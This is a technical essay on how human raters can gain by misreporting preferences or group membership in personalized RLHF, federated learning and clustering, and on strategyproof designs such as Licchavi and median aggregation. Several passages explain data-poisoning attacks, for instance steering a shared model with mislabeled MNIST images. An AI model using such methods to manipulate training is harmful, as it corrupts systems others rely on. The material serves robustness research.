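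Raters who choose between pairs have less influence than this example suggests, because training by maximum likelihood limits the effect of each answer. Suppose that every rater judges equally many pairs, half differing by 1 in brevity alone and half by 1 in humor alone. If the shared direction ignores humor, the model gives each of Carla's humor choices a probability of one half, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 2, or about 0.69, per choice, however consistent she is. Representing an honest rater's preference with a gap of 1 raises it by about 0.11 per choice. If Carla always picks the funnier response, and the cap is high enough to fit her answers, she outweighs six honest brevity fans but not seven. She could gain more influence by answering more pairs if the developer lets volunteers answer as many as they like.

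### When there is room for everyone

Raters no longer have this reason to misreport if the developer allows two shared dimensions. Every report then fits exactly, so each rater's model equals her own report whatever the others say. Carla gets humor by reporting (0, 1), and the single-rater argument for honesty applies again. The realizability assumption therefore matters for incentives as well as accuracy, because it rules out the shortage of shared dimensions that made Carla lie.

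With limited data, a rater may still gain by lying, but Park and colleagues' bound limits how much. If honest answers give Carla a policy within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best one for her, no lie can gain her more than $\varepsilon$. This argument requires the other raters to be honest, because the theorem assumes that all the data are honest. Honesty is therefore an approximate equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than honesty being each rater's best choice whatever others report. A rater who wants to harm others could still exploit the shared part by reporting a strong taste that nobody has, which would use up a dimension that somebody else needed.

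Research on recommender systems gives some idea of how often shared representations are too limited. Many of these systems use the same inner-product form, with one list of numbers for each user and one for each item. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) proves that the number of dimensions limits how many different rankings such a model can express. It also finds that low-dimensional models widen the gap in rank between popular and niche items.

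Adding dimensions may not be enough for a model to capture a user's combination of tastes. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (2021) describes synthetic users who liked a minority topic and one majority topic equally. Over 99% of the items recommended to them came from the minority topic, compared with about 45% under their true tastes. Raising the number of dimensions to as many as 128 improved the model's prediction error but did not make it easier for users to get the combinations of items they liked. The simulated users were honest, so the result concerns capacity and training, but it suggests that a model with enough dimensions in theory may still fail to use them.

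*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* analyzes a case like Carla's on a larger scale, in which majority users overrate a minority's items so that the recommender picks up the minority's tastes. The majority users must raise their ratings enough to lift the minority's pattern above the recommender's cutoff, but not so much that the system misclassifies them as minority users.

The paper also tests collective action on Goodreads, a site where readers record books. The researchers trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books, and it mostly recommended popular books to readers with niche tastes. They then changed the training data so that 80% of the readers of popular books had also added niche books and authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved considerably, while overall accuracy barely changed. This suggests the model was probably able to represent niche tastes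 but had lacked data about them. Because the collective was very large, the test provides little evidence about what one rater could do.

### Licchavi: limiting each user's pull

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and Hoang (2021), in *Strategyproof Learning*, proposed a design called Licchavi that protects a different shared part. It takes the features as fixed and gives each user *n* a private list of weights $\theta_n$. It also fits a common list, $\rho$, which helps users who have given few answers and can serve as a collective decision. In a simple form, training minimizes

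$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}(\theta_n, D_n) \;+\; \lambda \sum_n \sum_j |\theta_{nj} - \rho_j| \;+\; \lambda_0 \lVert \rho \rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly user *n*'s weights fit her answers $D_n$, and *j* runs over the individual weights. The middle term pulls each user's weights and the common weights toward each other. The last term keeps the common weights from growing without limit.

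The middle term uses unsquared distance. If it used squared distance, a user's pull on $\rho$ would grow in proportion to her distance from it, so she could offset any number of honest users by reporting something far enough away. With unsquared distance, she pulls on each weight with force $\lambda$ whether she is slightly or extremely far away. The authors call this "one voter, one unit force." If the three raters in the bluntness example give many answers and the last term is small, squared distance puts $\rho$ near the average of their ideals, which Carla can raise by exaggerating. Unsquared distance puts it at the median, which her exaggeration doesn't move.

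Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that if the system penalizes the distance between private and common weights raised to a power above 1, such as the square, a single user can move the common weights as close as she likes to any target. She can then use the common weights to do the same to another user's private weights. If the penalty uses unsquared distance, the number of answers the system needs from a user to learn her weights does not depend on what others submit.

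Suppose Carla's own answers put her at 0.9, the misfit term is $(\theta - 0.9)^2$, and $\lambda = 0.4$. If a saboteur lowers $\rho$ to −10, the squared penalty moves Carla's setting to about −2.2. The unsquared penalty moves it only to 0.7, however far $\rho$ falls.

Their main theorem concerns a user who wants the common weights, or other people's weights, to be as close as possible to her own. Licchavi is strategyproof for her if each question reveals information about only one weight. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional problems. For each weight, the other users' answers determine the interval of values she can bring about. An honest report achieves her ideal value if it lies inside the interval, and the nearest end of the interval otherwise.

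This condition is hard to meet in RLHF, where two responses usually differ in length, tone and accuracy at once. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that without it, no fixed factor limits how much a user can gain by lying. They suggest choosing new axes along which the other users' combined loss splits approximately into separate parts. With many users, this should make the system approximately strategyproof, but they leave the full analysis to later work.

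They also bound the damage from arbitrary data when honest users hold a majority of the voting weight. If dishonest users hold 10% of the voting weight, they can move the common weights by up to 4.5 times the distance between the honest users' common weights and the honest user furthest from them. The factor stays above 4 even when the dishonest minority is tiny, so the bound limits the damage but still allows quite a lot.

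The strategyproofness theorem compares lying with providing a *large* honest dataset. A user who gives few answers can still improve her own model by exaggerating. In the example above, if Carla answers honestly, the penalty leaves her model at 0.7, but she can get exactly 0.9 by answering as if her ideal were 1.1. With ten times as many answers, honesty gets her 0.88, so she has almost no reason to exaggerate.

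Licchavi also doesn't solve the shortage in the one-dimension example, because it assumes a given set of features, and Carla lied to get humor included among them. The proofs cover models such as linear and logistic regression, whose loss is convex, meaning that any local minimum is also a global minimum. A developer could therefore apply Licchavi to private weights on top of a frozen representation, but its guarantees would not cover training the representation. Tournesol, a platform that uses contributors' judgments to recommend videos, has deployed the algorithm.

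### Strategic users in federated learning

Research on federated learning has studied the same problem as a matter of computer security. There, users keep their data on their own devices and send the server only proposed changes to a shared model. Personalized versions give each user a private model and tie it to the shared one, often with a squared penalty. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) asked whether a user who can only submit false data is less dangerous than one who can tamper with the proposed changes.

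They proved that in convex problems, a user with enough false answers can bring the shared model as close as she likes to any point that a tampering user could steer it toward in the long run. This holds if the system learns any user's preferred model once she supplies enough data. A rater therefore needs no access to the training software, but she does need to give many answers or unusually influential ones. In linear regression with a squared penalty, a single data point can be enough, but its values must grow with the number of users, so a basic check for outliers could catch it.

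In the attack, the strategic user watches how the shared model moved in the last round, infers what the others sent, and sends whatever change brings the model closest to her target. Against a squared penalty, she provably reaches the target. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each and tried to get every digit labeled as the next one up, with 9 labeled as 0. She succeeded against the squared penalty but failed against the unsquared one. She could also carry out the attack with mislabeled images alone, using only 2,000 against the honest users' combined 60,000.

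The attacker here wanted to sabotage the classifier by making it always wrong, but the same method would work equally well for a rater who wants the shared model to match her real taste. The researchers also succeeded with a similar attack on the last layer of a deeper network trained on color photographs, with the earlier layers fixed. That setup is close to private weights on a frozen representation, except that the attacker targets the common weights that tie the private ones together.

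Changing the penalty to limit the straight-line length of each user's pull, as in this experiment, still leaves a slight incentive to misreport. Licchavi limits the pull on each weight separately, which is why its theorem needs questions about one weight at a time. Disagreement among honest users also limits how well any algorithm can protect the shared model. If 10 of 100 users are dishonest, no algorithm can guarantee to keep the shared model's distance from the honest average below about 11% of the largest distance between two honest users. Strong protection is therefore possible only when honest users roughly agree, but personalization is most useful when they disagree.

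*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reports that poisoned data remain effective in many realistic federated settings. Work on incentives sometimes concerns how much data participants contribute. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026), for example, represents each participant's contribution by a single number, the size of its dataset, and does not model false data.

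*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) studies participants who exaggerate for their own benefit. They care only about how accurate the shared model is on their own data. In one example, four participants have ideal settings of 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the one who wants 2 cares three times as strongly as the others. If everyone is honest, training settles at 1.25. If the participant who wants 0 triples the model changes it sends, training settles at about 0.94, which is better for that participant and worse for the one who wants 2.

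Chakarov and colleagues also studied a simpler problem in which everyone may exaggerate. Each participant wants an estimate of its own average, and the server averages their messages. With many participants, they exaggerate on average in equilibrium, which makes the shared estimate biased and noisier and increases every participant's error. The researchers propose payments to prevent this. They study one model for everybody, so in a personalized system their result applies to the common weights that the server averages. A user with enough data of her own depends little on those weights.

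## Theory: groups, clusters and false claims of membership

A developer who fits one reward model per group has to know who belongs to which group, either from the raters' own declarations or from an algorithm that sorts them by their answers. A person who declares a false group while labeling changes the model itself, and therefore what other people get, whereas a person who does so when using a finished system changes only which model she gets.

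### False claims when using the system

Suppose that the developer has finished a model for each group and asks each new user which group she belongs to. She has a reason to tell the truth only if her own group's model serves her at least as well as every other group's. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turned this idea into two conditions. They studied models that predict an outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease, and assumed that people want accurate predictions. Let $R_g(h)$ be the error rate of a model $h$ among members of group $g$, let $h_g$ be the model that a person gets by reporting group $g$, and let $h_0$ be a generic model that the developer trained without group information. The conditions are

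$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{and} \quad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'})$$

for every group $g$ and every other group $g'$. The first condition, rationality, means that no group does better on average by withholding its membership. The second, envy-freeness, means that no group does better on average by claiming to be another group. The authors call a model that meets both conditions fair in its use of group information.

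Their Proposition 2 states that if both conditions hold, each person minimizes her expected error by reporting her group truthfully. This follows directly from the conditions, which ensure that no alternative gives her a lower expected error. An alternative may give the same error, however, and the authors note that a person may still withhold her group if she finds the gain from reporting it too small.

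The same conditions apply to an AI assistant, with the error rate replaced by the average reward that group members get from a policy. A developer who picks the truly best policy for each group from one common set satisfies both conditions, because that set also contains the generic policy and every other group's policy. The proof is the same as for a single rater, with a group in Carla's place. It fails for similar reasons, when the model is too coarse or the data are too scarce.

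Suriyakumar and colleagues give a small example of a personalized model that is too coarse. Of 101 people, 25 young men and 25 old women have a condition, while 24 young women and 27 old men do not. A generic model makes the fewest errors, 50, by predicting that nobody has it. The personalized model has one adjustment for age and one for sex but cannot adjust for combinations of the two, so it must get at least one of the four groups wrong. It makes the fewest errors when that group is the smallest, the young women. This leaves 24 errors, all among young women, for whom the generic model made none. A young woman would get a correct prediction by claiming to be an old man.

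The researchers also tested nine models on each of six clinical datasets. One common design was a logistic regression with a separate adjustment for each attribute. With that design, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in its error rate on four of the six datasets. In a model that predicted deaths among patients with acute kidney injury, men whose race the data listed as "other" would have lowered their test error by 5.6% by reporting any other race. These calculations show that misreporting would have benefited some patients, but they don't show that any patient misreported.

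Training a separate model for each group avoids the problem of coarseness but needs enough data from every group. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, proved that separately trained classifiers satisfy both conditions with probability at least $1-\delta$ if every group's own classifier beats the alternatives on the training data and every group supplies at least

$$n_g \ge \frac{64 \ln |\mathcal{H}| + 4 \ln\!\big(2|\mathcal{G}|^2/\delta\big)}{\varepsilon_g^2}$$

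examples. Here $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate classifiers, $|\mathcal{G}|$ is the number of groups, and $\varepsilon_g$ is the smallest margin by which group $g$'s classifier beats the alternatives. With 1,000 candidates, four groups, a 95% guarantee and a margin of 10 percentage points, this comes to about 47,000 examples per group. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number and not a necessary one.

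Scarce data can give members of small groups a reason to lie about their group. Suppose Carla's group is small and its members all want a bluntness of 0.9, but their few answers lead to an estimate of 0.6. If a larger group has a well-estimated model set at 0.8, she gets a model closer to what she wants by claiming to belong to that group.

A developer can remove such a motive by giving each group whichever available model serves it best, as Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend. If young women do better under the generic model, the developer can assign it to them, so they no longer have a reason to hide or misstate who they are. This works only if the developer has enough fresh data from each group to tell which model serves it best.

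*Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system that lets people withhold any attribute when they use the model and shows them how much accuracy they would gain by disclosing it. People who disclose more must get better predictions on average, and people who disclose nothing must do at least as well as under the generic model. In a version of the example above, letting people opt out lowers the total number of errors from 24 to zero.

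The authors assume that each person weighs the gain in accuracy against the drawbacks of disclosure, so some people will withhold a group even when stating it would make their predictions more accurate. They warn against guessing the missing group, because even a correct guess can leave a person with worse predictions than the generic model would give her. Their incentive condition only compares telling the truth with withholding information, so they would also need envy-freeness to rule out false claims to another group.

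### Individuals who differ from their group

Both fair-use conditions concern group averages, so they can hold even when some members would gain by lying. Suppose a group's three members want a bluntness of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and its model uses their average, 0.4. Another group's model is set at 0.8. On average, the members' preferences are 0.2 away from their own model and 0.4 away from the other, so the group satisfies envy-freeness. But the member who wants 0.7 is 0.3 away from her own group's model and only 0.1 away from the other, so she does better by claiming to belong to the other group. Proposition 2 covers a person who knows only what her group membership implies about her tastes, but most people know more.

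*Envy-Free Classification* (2018) defines a stricter standard, under which no individual prefers the outcome that anyone else gets. It also defines a looser version, which allows envy above a set amount in only a small share of pairs of people. A developer with a few group models can rarely meet the strict standard, but can let users choose among all the models. The member who wants 0.7 would then pick 0.8 without having to lie.

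People may also want something other than a good fit. Joren and colleagues assume that people want accurate predictions, but note that this fails when, for example, a model predicts the risk of organ failure for transplant decisions, since a patient may benefit from a high score. Similarly, if an AI assistant gives doctors franker answers about drug doses, a user who wants those answers could have a reason to claim to be a doctor, even if the ordinary model otherwise suits her. The developer can't remove this motive by letting everyone choose their group, because the group exists to restrict who gets those answers.

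If the models are no longer being trained, a false claim of this kind does not change what other users get. It does if the developer keeps training each group's model on feedback from the users who declared that group. A user who picked another group's model because she liked it would then also change it through her feedback.

### False claims while labeling

A rater who falsely claims to belong to another group while labeling helps train that group's reward model instead of her own. She gains nothing from this if she uses and cares about only her own group's model. She has a reason to misreport her group if she plans to use the other group's model, if she cares about what its members receive, or if the developer combines the group models into one policy for everybody.

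When the developer combines the models, a rater's influence depends on how much weight each group gets. Suppose 90 raters belong to one group and 10 to another, and each gives one label. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight to stop the large one from dominating, a label in the large group carries 1/180 of the total weight and a label in the small group carries 1/20, nine times as much.

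Suppose also that everyone in the large group wants a bluntness of 0.2, everyone in the small group wants 0.8, and each group's model averages its members' reports. The shared system averages the two models, which gives 0.5. If one member of the large group claims to belong to the small one and answers every question honestly, the small group's average falls to about 0.75 and the shared system to about 0.47. To move the shared system as far while staying in her own group, she would have to report about −4.7. If ten members switch, the shared system falls to 0.35. The advantage of switching shrinks as more people do it, because after ten switches a label in the small group moves the shared system only four times as far as one in the large group.

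Using medians inside each group protects against exaggerated answers but doesn't solve this problem. One switcher would not move the small group's median, but eleven would form a majority of that group and set its model, and therefore the whole system, to 0.2. So a rule that is strategyproof for answers may still be easy to manipulate through false claims of membership. Developers can verify some memberships, such as a professional license, but often have to take a rater's word for her age, ethnicity or political views. Online workers may misstate these just to qualify for paid tasks. If one person reports on behalf of a whole group, she could also misstate its size.

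### Objectives that protect the worst-off group

Some developers go beyond equal weights and train the policy to serve whichever group it currently serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, gave a reason to do this. They proved that a single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the raters. The distance between the parameters of that model and those that describe group $g$ is at least

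$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_g)}{4D}$$

where $\eta_g$ is the group's share, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the response features. If two groups were equally distinctive, this minimum error would be nine times as large for a group with a 10% share as for one with a 90% share. The authors therefore infer groups from the data, fit a reward model to each, and train one policy to maximize the reward of the worst-off group.

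Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, use the same principle with declared groups and no separate reward models. They attach each rater's group to the prompt and adjust the policy directly from the comparisons. If $L_g(\pi)$ measures how badly a policy $\pi$ predicts group $g$'s choices, averaged over that group's $N_g$ answers, they solve

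$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\alpha} \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi)$$

where the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. For each answer, their algorithm raises the weight of that answer's group according to how badly the policy predicts it, and rescales all the weights so that they still add up to 1. It then adjusts the policy by a step proportional to $N\alpha_g/N_g$, where $N$ is the total number of answers.

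With groups of 90 and 10 and equal weights, an answer from the small group gets a step of 5 and one from the large group gets about 0.56, the same ratio of nine. If the policy serves the small group badly and that group's weight rises to 0.8, the steps become 8 and 0.22, so an answer from the small group counts 36 times as much as one from the large group. A false claim of membership therefore has the most influence in the groups that the algorithm protects most.

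These weights affect the final result only if fitting one group's answers better means fitting the other's worse. Because the prompt contains the group, a flexible enough network could fit each group's answers separately, and changing the weights would not change the best fit for either group. A false claim of membership would then affect only users who later state the same group. But real networks share most of their parameters across groups, and in one version the authors analyze, a single set of last-layer weights serves every group.

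A false claim under this objective can also backfire. Suppose ten members of a group all prefer response *a* to *b*, and an outsider claims membership and reports the opposite. The policy's best prediction is now *a* with probability 10/11, so the group's average loss cannot fall below about 0.30, when it could have been close to zero. The algorithm does not distinguish a group that the policy serves badly from a group whose members disagree, so it raises the group's weight. Most of the extra weight goes to the ten members whom the outsider opposes. She is more likely to gain if she brings enough allies to change the group's majority. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too cautious and lower average performance, and they explore a compromise with ordinary training.

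Raters with moderate tastes have a different motive for claiming false membership. Suppose that three groups want a bluntness of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and that the policy minimizes the largest distance from any group's setting. The best choice is 0.55, halfway between the two extremes. The middle group has no influence, since it could report anything from 0.2 to 0.9 without changing the result. If one of its members falsely claims to belong to the 0.9 group, which has ten raters, and honestly reports 0.4, that group's average falls to about 0.85 and the policy to about 0.53, which is closer to what she wants. Raters in an extreme group can move the policy by exaggerating their own rewards, so they don't need a false label.

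### Clusters that an algorithm infers

A developer can avoid false claims of group membership by not asking raters to declare a group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) pursues preference guarantees like those above for classifiers without using sensitive attributes. In RLHF, the developer can group raters by their answers, so raters can influence their assignment only through those answers.

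The clustering algorithm of Park and colleagues starts from the shared representation that all raters' answers have trained, which it keeps fixed. It then looks for $K$ sets of weights, one per cluster, that solve

$$\max_{\theta_{(1)},\dots,\theta_{(K)}} \; \sum_{i} \max_{k} \sum_{j} \log P_{\theta_{(k)}}\big(o_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $o_i^{(j)}$ is rater $i$'s choice on her *j*-th pair. The inner maximum assigns each rater to the cluster whose weights make her choices most probable. The algorithm then trains one policy per cluster. In practice it alternates between assigning raters to clusters and refitting the clusters, since solving for both at once is hard.

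Once the clusters' models are fixed, this assignment encourages honesty because each rater gets the model that best fits her answers. A rater with few answers might still be assigned to the wrong cluster by chance, and she can lower that risk by making her answers more consistent than her actual preferences, as in the single-rater case.

She may also be able to change the clusters themselves. Suppose that each rater's taste is a point on a line and that the algorithm places $K$ models to minimize the total distance between raters and their nearest models. Economists and computer scientists call this problem facility location. For example, a government that wants to build $K$ libraries asks residents where they live, and each resident wants a library as close to home as possible. The clustering algorithm maximizes probability instead of minimizing distance, but the structure is the same because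 each rater affects the objective only through the model that suits her best. Within any given cluster, the median of the members' tastes minimizes total distance.

Suppose that there are two models and four raters, with tastes of −1, −1, 0 and 1.1. If everyone is honest, the algorithm has two sensible ways to divide them:

| Clusters | Total distance if everyone is honest | Total distance if the rater at 0 reports 0.2 |
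|---|---|---|
| {−1, −1, middle rater} and {1.1} | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| {−1, −1} and {middle rater, 1.1} | 1.1 | 0.9 |

When everyone reports honestly, the algorithm groups the rater at 0 with the two raters at −1. The cluster's median is −1, so her model is 1 away from her true taste. If she reports 0.2, the algorithm groups her with the rater at 1.1. That cluster's median, taken as the midpoint of its two reports, is 0.65, so her model is only 0.65 away from her true taste. The rater at 1.1, whose model used to fit perfectly, now has one that is 0.45 away. The total distance between raters' true tastes and their models rises from 1.0 to 1.1.

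The middle rater does even better with a smaller lie. Any report above 0.05 changes the clusters, and a report of 0.06 gives her a model at 0.58. The rater at 1.1 can respond by lying too. If the middle rater reports 0.2 and the rater at 1.1 reports 1.41, the first division becomes best again, and the rater at 1.1 gets a model at 1.41. This is 0.31 from her true taste, compared with 0.45 if she reports honestly. The middle rater is then back with a model at −1 and could exaggerate further.

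Neither rater would have this motive with one model or with three. With one model, the developer could use the second-lowest of the four reports, a form of the median that no rater can move in her favor. With three, each of the three distinct tastes would get its own model. As with shared dimensions, the motive comes from having more than one model but too few for each taste to have its own.

A single rater also matters less in a large population. If 1,000 identical raters replaced each of the four, one of those at 0 could not move either model by reporting 0.2, because all 1,000 would have to report it. A rater in a large pool can therefore treat the models as fixed unless two ways of dividing the raters are almost equally good.

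### The cost of strategyproof clustering

A developer might look for a different rule that gives no rater a reason to lie. Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, proved that on a line, there are good rules of this kind for one facility but hardly any for more. They judge a rule by its approximation ratio, the largest factor by which its total distance can exceed the smallest possible total.

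With one facility, the median is strategyproof and optimal if the rule always takes the lower of the two middle reports, not their midpoint, when the number of people is even. With two facilities and at least five people, every deterministic strategyproof rule with a bounded ratio either has a dictator, who always gets a facility at her own location, or always places the facilities at the leftmost and rightmost reports. Procaccia and Tennenholtz had proposed the second rule, Two-Extremes. It is strategyproof because a person between the extremes changes nothing by reporting another point between them, and reporting a point beyond either one only moves a facility further from her.

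Two-Extremes is optimal for the four raters above, where it puts the models at −1 and 1.1. But its ratio for *n* people is *n* − 2, and Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no strategyproof rule without randomness can do better in the worst case. If one rater wants a bluntness of 0.1, another wants 0.9, and 98 want 0.5, the best pair of models exactly matches the 98 and one of the other two, for a total distance of 0.4. Two-Extremes puts the models at 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves each of the 98 at a distance of 0.4 and raises the total to 39.2. A saboteur can also take complete control of one model by reporting a value further out than anyone else's.

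The results are worse for three or more facilities. Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no strategyproof rule without randomness can both treat all people alike and have a bounded ratio, even with only one more person than facilities. They also used an example with three people on a star, a shape in which several lines meet at one point, to prove that moving beyond a line can rule out a bounded ratio with two facilities. RLHF raters differ in many ways at once, so a line is an optimistic simplification. But these are worst-case results, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much total distance a strategyproof rule would add for a typical population.

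Randomness helps with two facilities. According to Fotakis and Tzamos, Lu and colleagues proved that a rule called Proportional is strategyproof and has a ratio of 4 for any number of people, even when tastes do not lie on a line. The rule places the first facility at a randomly chosen person's location and the second at another person's, chosen with probability proportional to her distance from the first. In the four-rater example, the rater at 0 is on average about 0.54 from her model if she is honest, and the total distance averages about 1.17, compared with the optimum of 1.0. But the rule sets each model to one person's taste, and one person rarely supplies enough answers to train a model well. It is also not strategyproof with more than two facilities.

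How close a strategyproof rule can come to the optimum also depends heavily on the objective. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games with Candidate Locations* (2020) studies a planner who can build only on certain sites, much as a developer might choose from a few ready-made models. With two facilities on a line, choosing the sites closest to the leftmost and rightmost people is strategyproof, and no coalition can lie in a way that benefits all its members. If the planner wants to minimize the largest distance anyone travels, this rule is never more than 3 times worse than the optimum, however many people there are, and no strategyproof rule without randomness can guarantee less. For total distance, the best possible ratio grows with the number of people. Requiring strategyproofness from a two-model system can therefore take a developer much further from the optimum when the goal is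 to serve the average rater than when it is to protect the worst-off rater.

A planner can do better still by restricting which facility each person may use. Fotakis and Tzamos describe a mechanism by Nissim and colleagues that combines an almost strategyproof random choice with a penalty that bars people from some facilities, so lying can leave a person with a worse one. The combined mechanism is strategyproof, and its average distance exceeds the optimum by roughly $1/n^{1/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 for 1,000 raters and 0.01 for a million. The clustering algorithm of Park and colleagues also decides which model each rater gets, but it does not deter the lie in the four-rater example, because the rater at 0 gets the model they want by reporting 0.2.

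## Theory: combining per-rater models into one policy

As the bluntness example showed, raters can still gain by lying to separate reward models if the developer then averages those models into one policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues found the same problem in two methods built for raters who disagree. They assume the developer has enough data to learn every rater's reported tastes perfectly, so the gains from lying come only from how the methods combine the models.

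### Gaining from a false dislike

One of these methods, Pessimistic Social Welfare, picks the policy with the highest average reward across raters, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. Suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Carla only about humor, so their weights on (brevity, humor) are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The system can give response *a*, with features (1/2, 1/2), or response *b*, with features (3/4, 0).

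| Reward | Response *a* | Response *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, honest | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Carla, honest | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Ana, reporting (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average if Ana reports (1, −1) | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If Ana and Carla are both honest, the system gives *a*, and Ana gets 1/2. If Ana claims to dislike humor as strongly as she likes brevity, the system gives *b*, and she gets 3/4. Carla's reward falls from 1/2 to 0, and the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Ana lies only about humor, which she doesn't care about, but her claim cancels Carla's preference for it. A perfect reward model of Ana's answers would reproduce this false dislike.

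MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the reward of the group the policy serves worst, has the same weakness, because a rater can gain by appearing worse off than she is. Suppose Carla now cares equally about both features, with weights (1/2, 1/2), and each rater is her own group. If both raters are honest, the lower of their two rewards is 1/2 for *a* and 3/8 for *b*, so the system chooses *a*. If Ana again reports (1, −1), her apparent reward from *a* is 0, so the system chooses *b* and she again gets 3/4 instead of 1/2.

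Kleine Buening and colleagues assume here that the policy always gives the same response. If the policy could mix responses, Ana's lie would lead it to give *a* three times in seven and *b* the rest of the time, which raises her average reward only to about 0.64. But she could then get about 0.73 by reporting a stronger dislike, (1, −10), so mixing reduces her gain from lying without removing the incentive.

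### A feature that nobody cares about

Ana's lie reduced the group's average reward by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single rater can eliminate almost all of the group's average reward by claiming to strongly value a feature that no rater values.

Here is their construction with numbers filled in. Ten raters want brevity and Carla wants humor, each with a weight of 1. The developer allows weights of up to 10. There are two available responses. One is about as brief as possible. The other isn't brief at all, has only a trace of humor (0.01), and consists almost entirely of rhyme, which nobody cares about. If everyone is honest, the brief response wins easily, with an average reward of about 0.91, but it gives Carla no reward.

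Exaggerating her love of humor would not help Carla. Even at the maximum weight of 10, the trace of humor in the rhyming response would add only 0.1 to its total score, while the brief response scores almost 10. If she claims to care only about rhyme, with a weight of 10, the rhyming response scores just above the brief one, and the system gives it to everyone. Carla gains 0.01, and the average reward falls to about 0.001. Making the trace of humor smaller can bring that average arbitrarily close to zero.

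The example depends on the honest raters using only a tenth of the permitted scale. If the cap were 1, they would all be at it already, and Carla's claim would count for only a tenth of their combined weight. A tight cap therefore limits this kind of damage, but it also stops raters with strong preferences from expressing them. A cap of 1 on each separate weight would not have prevented the lie in the first example, because none of Ana's reported weights exceeded 1 in size.

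### Why strategyproofness is costly in the worst case

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof aggregation rule is guaranteed to serve raters well on average. With *k* raters, every such rule achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible social welfare in the worst case, however much data it has. That is a third with three raters and 0.1% with 1,000.

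The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. The theorem covers voting rules that choose one winner based on each voter's ranking of the candidates. If at least three candidates can win and no voter can gain by submitting a false ranking, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favorite always wins.

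To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an election into a training problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, and each voter becomes a rater whose reward is 1 for her favorite response, slightly less than 1 for her second choice, and close to 0 for the rest. A strategyproof training procedure would then also be a strategyproof voting rule, so it must either follow one rater or always choose from the same two responses.

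Both possibilities can lead to low average reward. Suppose the procedure always follows Ana, who slightly prefers response *p* to response *q*, while Ben and Carla love *q* and get nothing from *p*. The procedure chooses *p*, for an average reward of 1/3, although *q* would have given nearly 1. If the procedure only ever chooses between two fixed responses, all the raters might love a third response and get almost nothing from those two.

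The theorem assumes that voters can rank the candidates in any order, so it doesn't rule out the median in the bluntness example, where a rater who wants 0.2 can't prefer 0.9 to 0.4. It also assumes that no money changes hands, so payments offer another way around it, as the next section discusses.

For procedures that choose responses partly at random, Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on a related theorem by Gibbard. As they state it, a strategyproof random rule must be a lottery over dictatorships and over rules that choose between two fixed candidates. They then describe raters who each have a different favorite but share a second choice they like almost as much. Such a lottery would rarely pick the shared second choice, so the average reward would again be about 1/*k*.

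This statement leaves out at least one kind of rule. A system could draw a rater at random and then give either of her two favorite responses with equal probability. She could not gain by lying, and in this example the system would give the shared second choice half the time, which is far better than 1/*k*. The limit still seems to hold, because the same system does badly when every rater ranks many private favorites above the shared response, but the proof needs to be changed to use that case.

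### Taking the median of each weight

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the outcomes a policy can reach form a box. In the two-feature case, a policy could set average brevity and average humor independently, each anywhere from −1 to 1.

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) for each rater, which is the set of weights that makes the choices she made in her own comparisons most probable. It then takes each feature's median weight across raters and trains the policy on those medians.

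Suppose first that the developer can observe every reported weight directly. The best policy in a box sets each feature to its upper limit if its median weight is positive and to its lower limit if that median is negative. So only the sign of each median matters, and with an odd number of raters, the method amounts to a majority vote on whether the system should have more or less of each feature.

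Carla, who wants more humor, can't do better than reporting her weight honestly in such a vote. If the median weight on humor is positive, she already has what she wants. If it is negative although she reported a positive weight, more than half of the raters reported negative weights, so raising hers changes nothing. Reporting a negative weight could only lower the median. The same argument covers all features at once, because her total reward is the sum of what she gets from each feature and the policy sets the features independently. The method is therefore exactly strategyproof under these conditions.

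The guarantee disappears if features come bundled. For example, the system might have to choose between the earlier responses, (1/2, 1/2) and (3/4, 0), for three raters. Ana's weights are (1, 0), and the others' are (−0.2, 1) and (−0.2, −1). The medians are −0.2 for brevity and 0 for humor, which favors the first response, so Ana gets 1/2. If she tells the same lie as before and reports (1, −1), the median for humor falls to −1, the system gives the second response, and she gets 3/4, the same gain as before.

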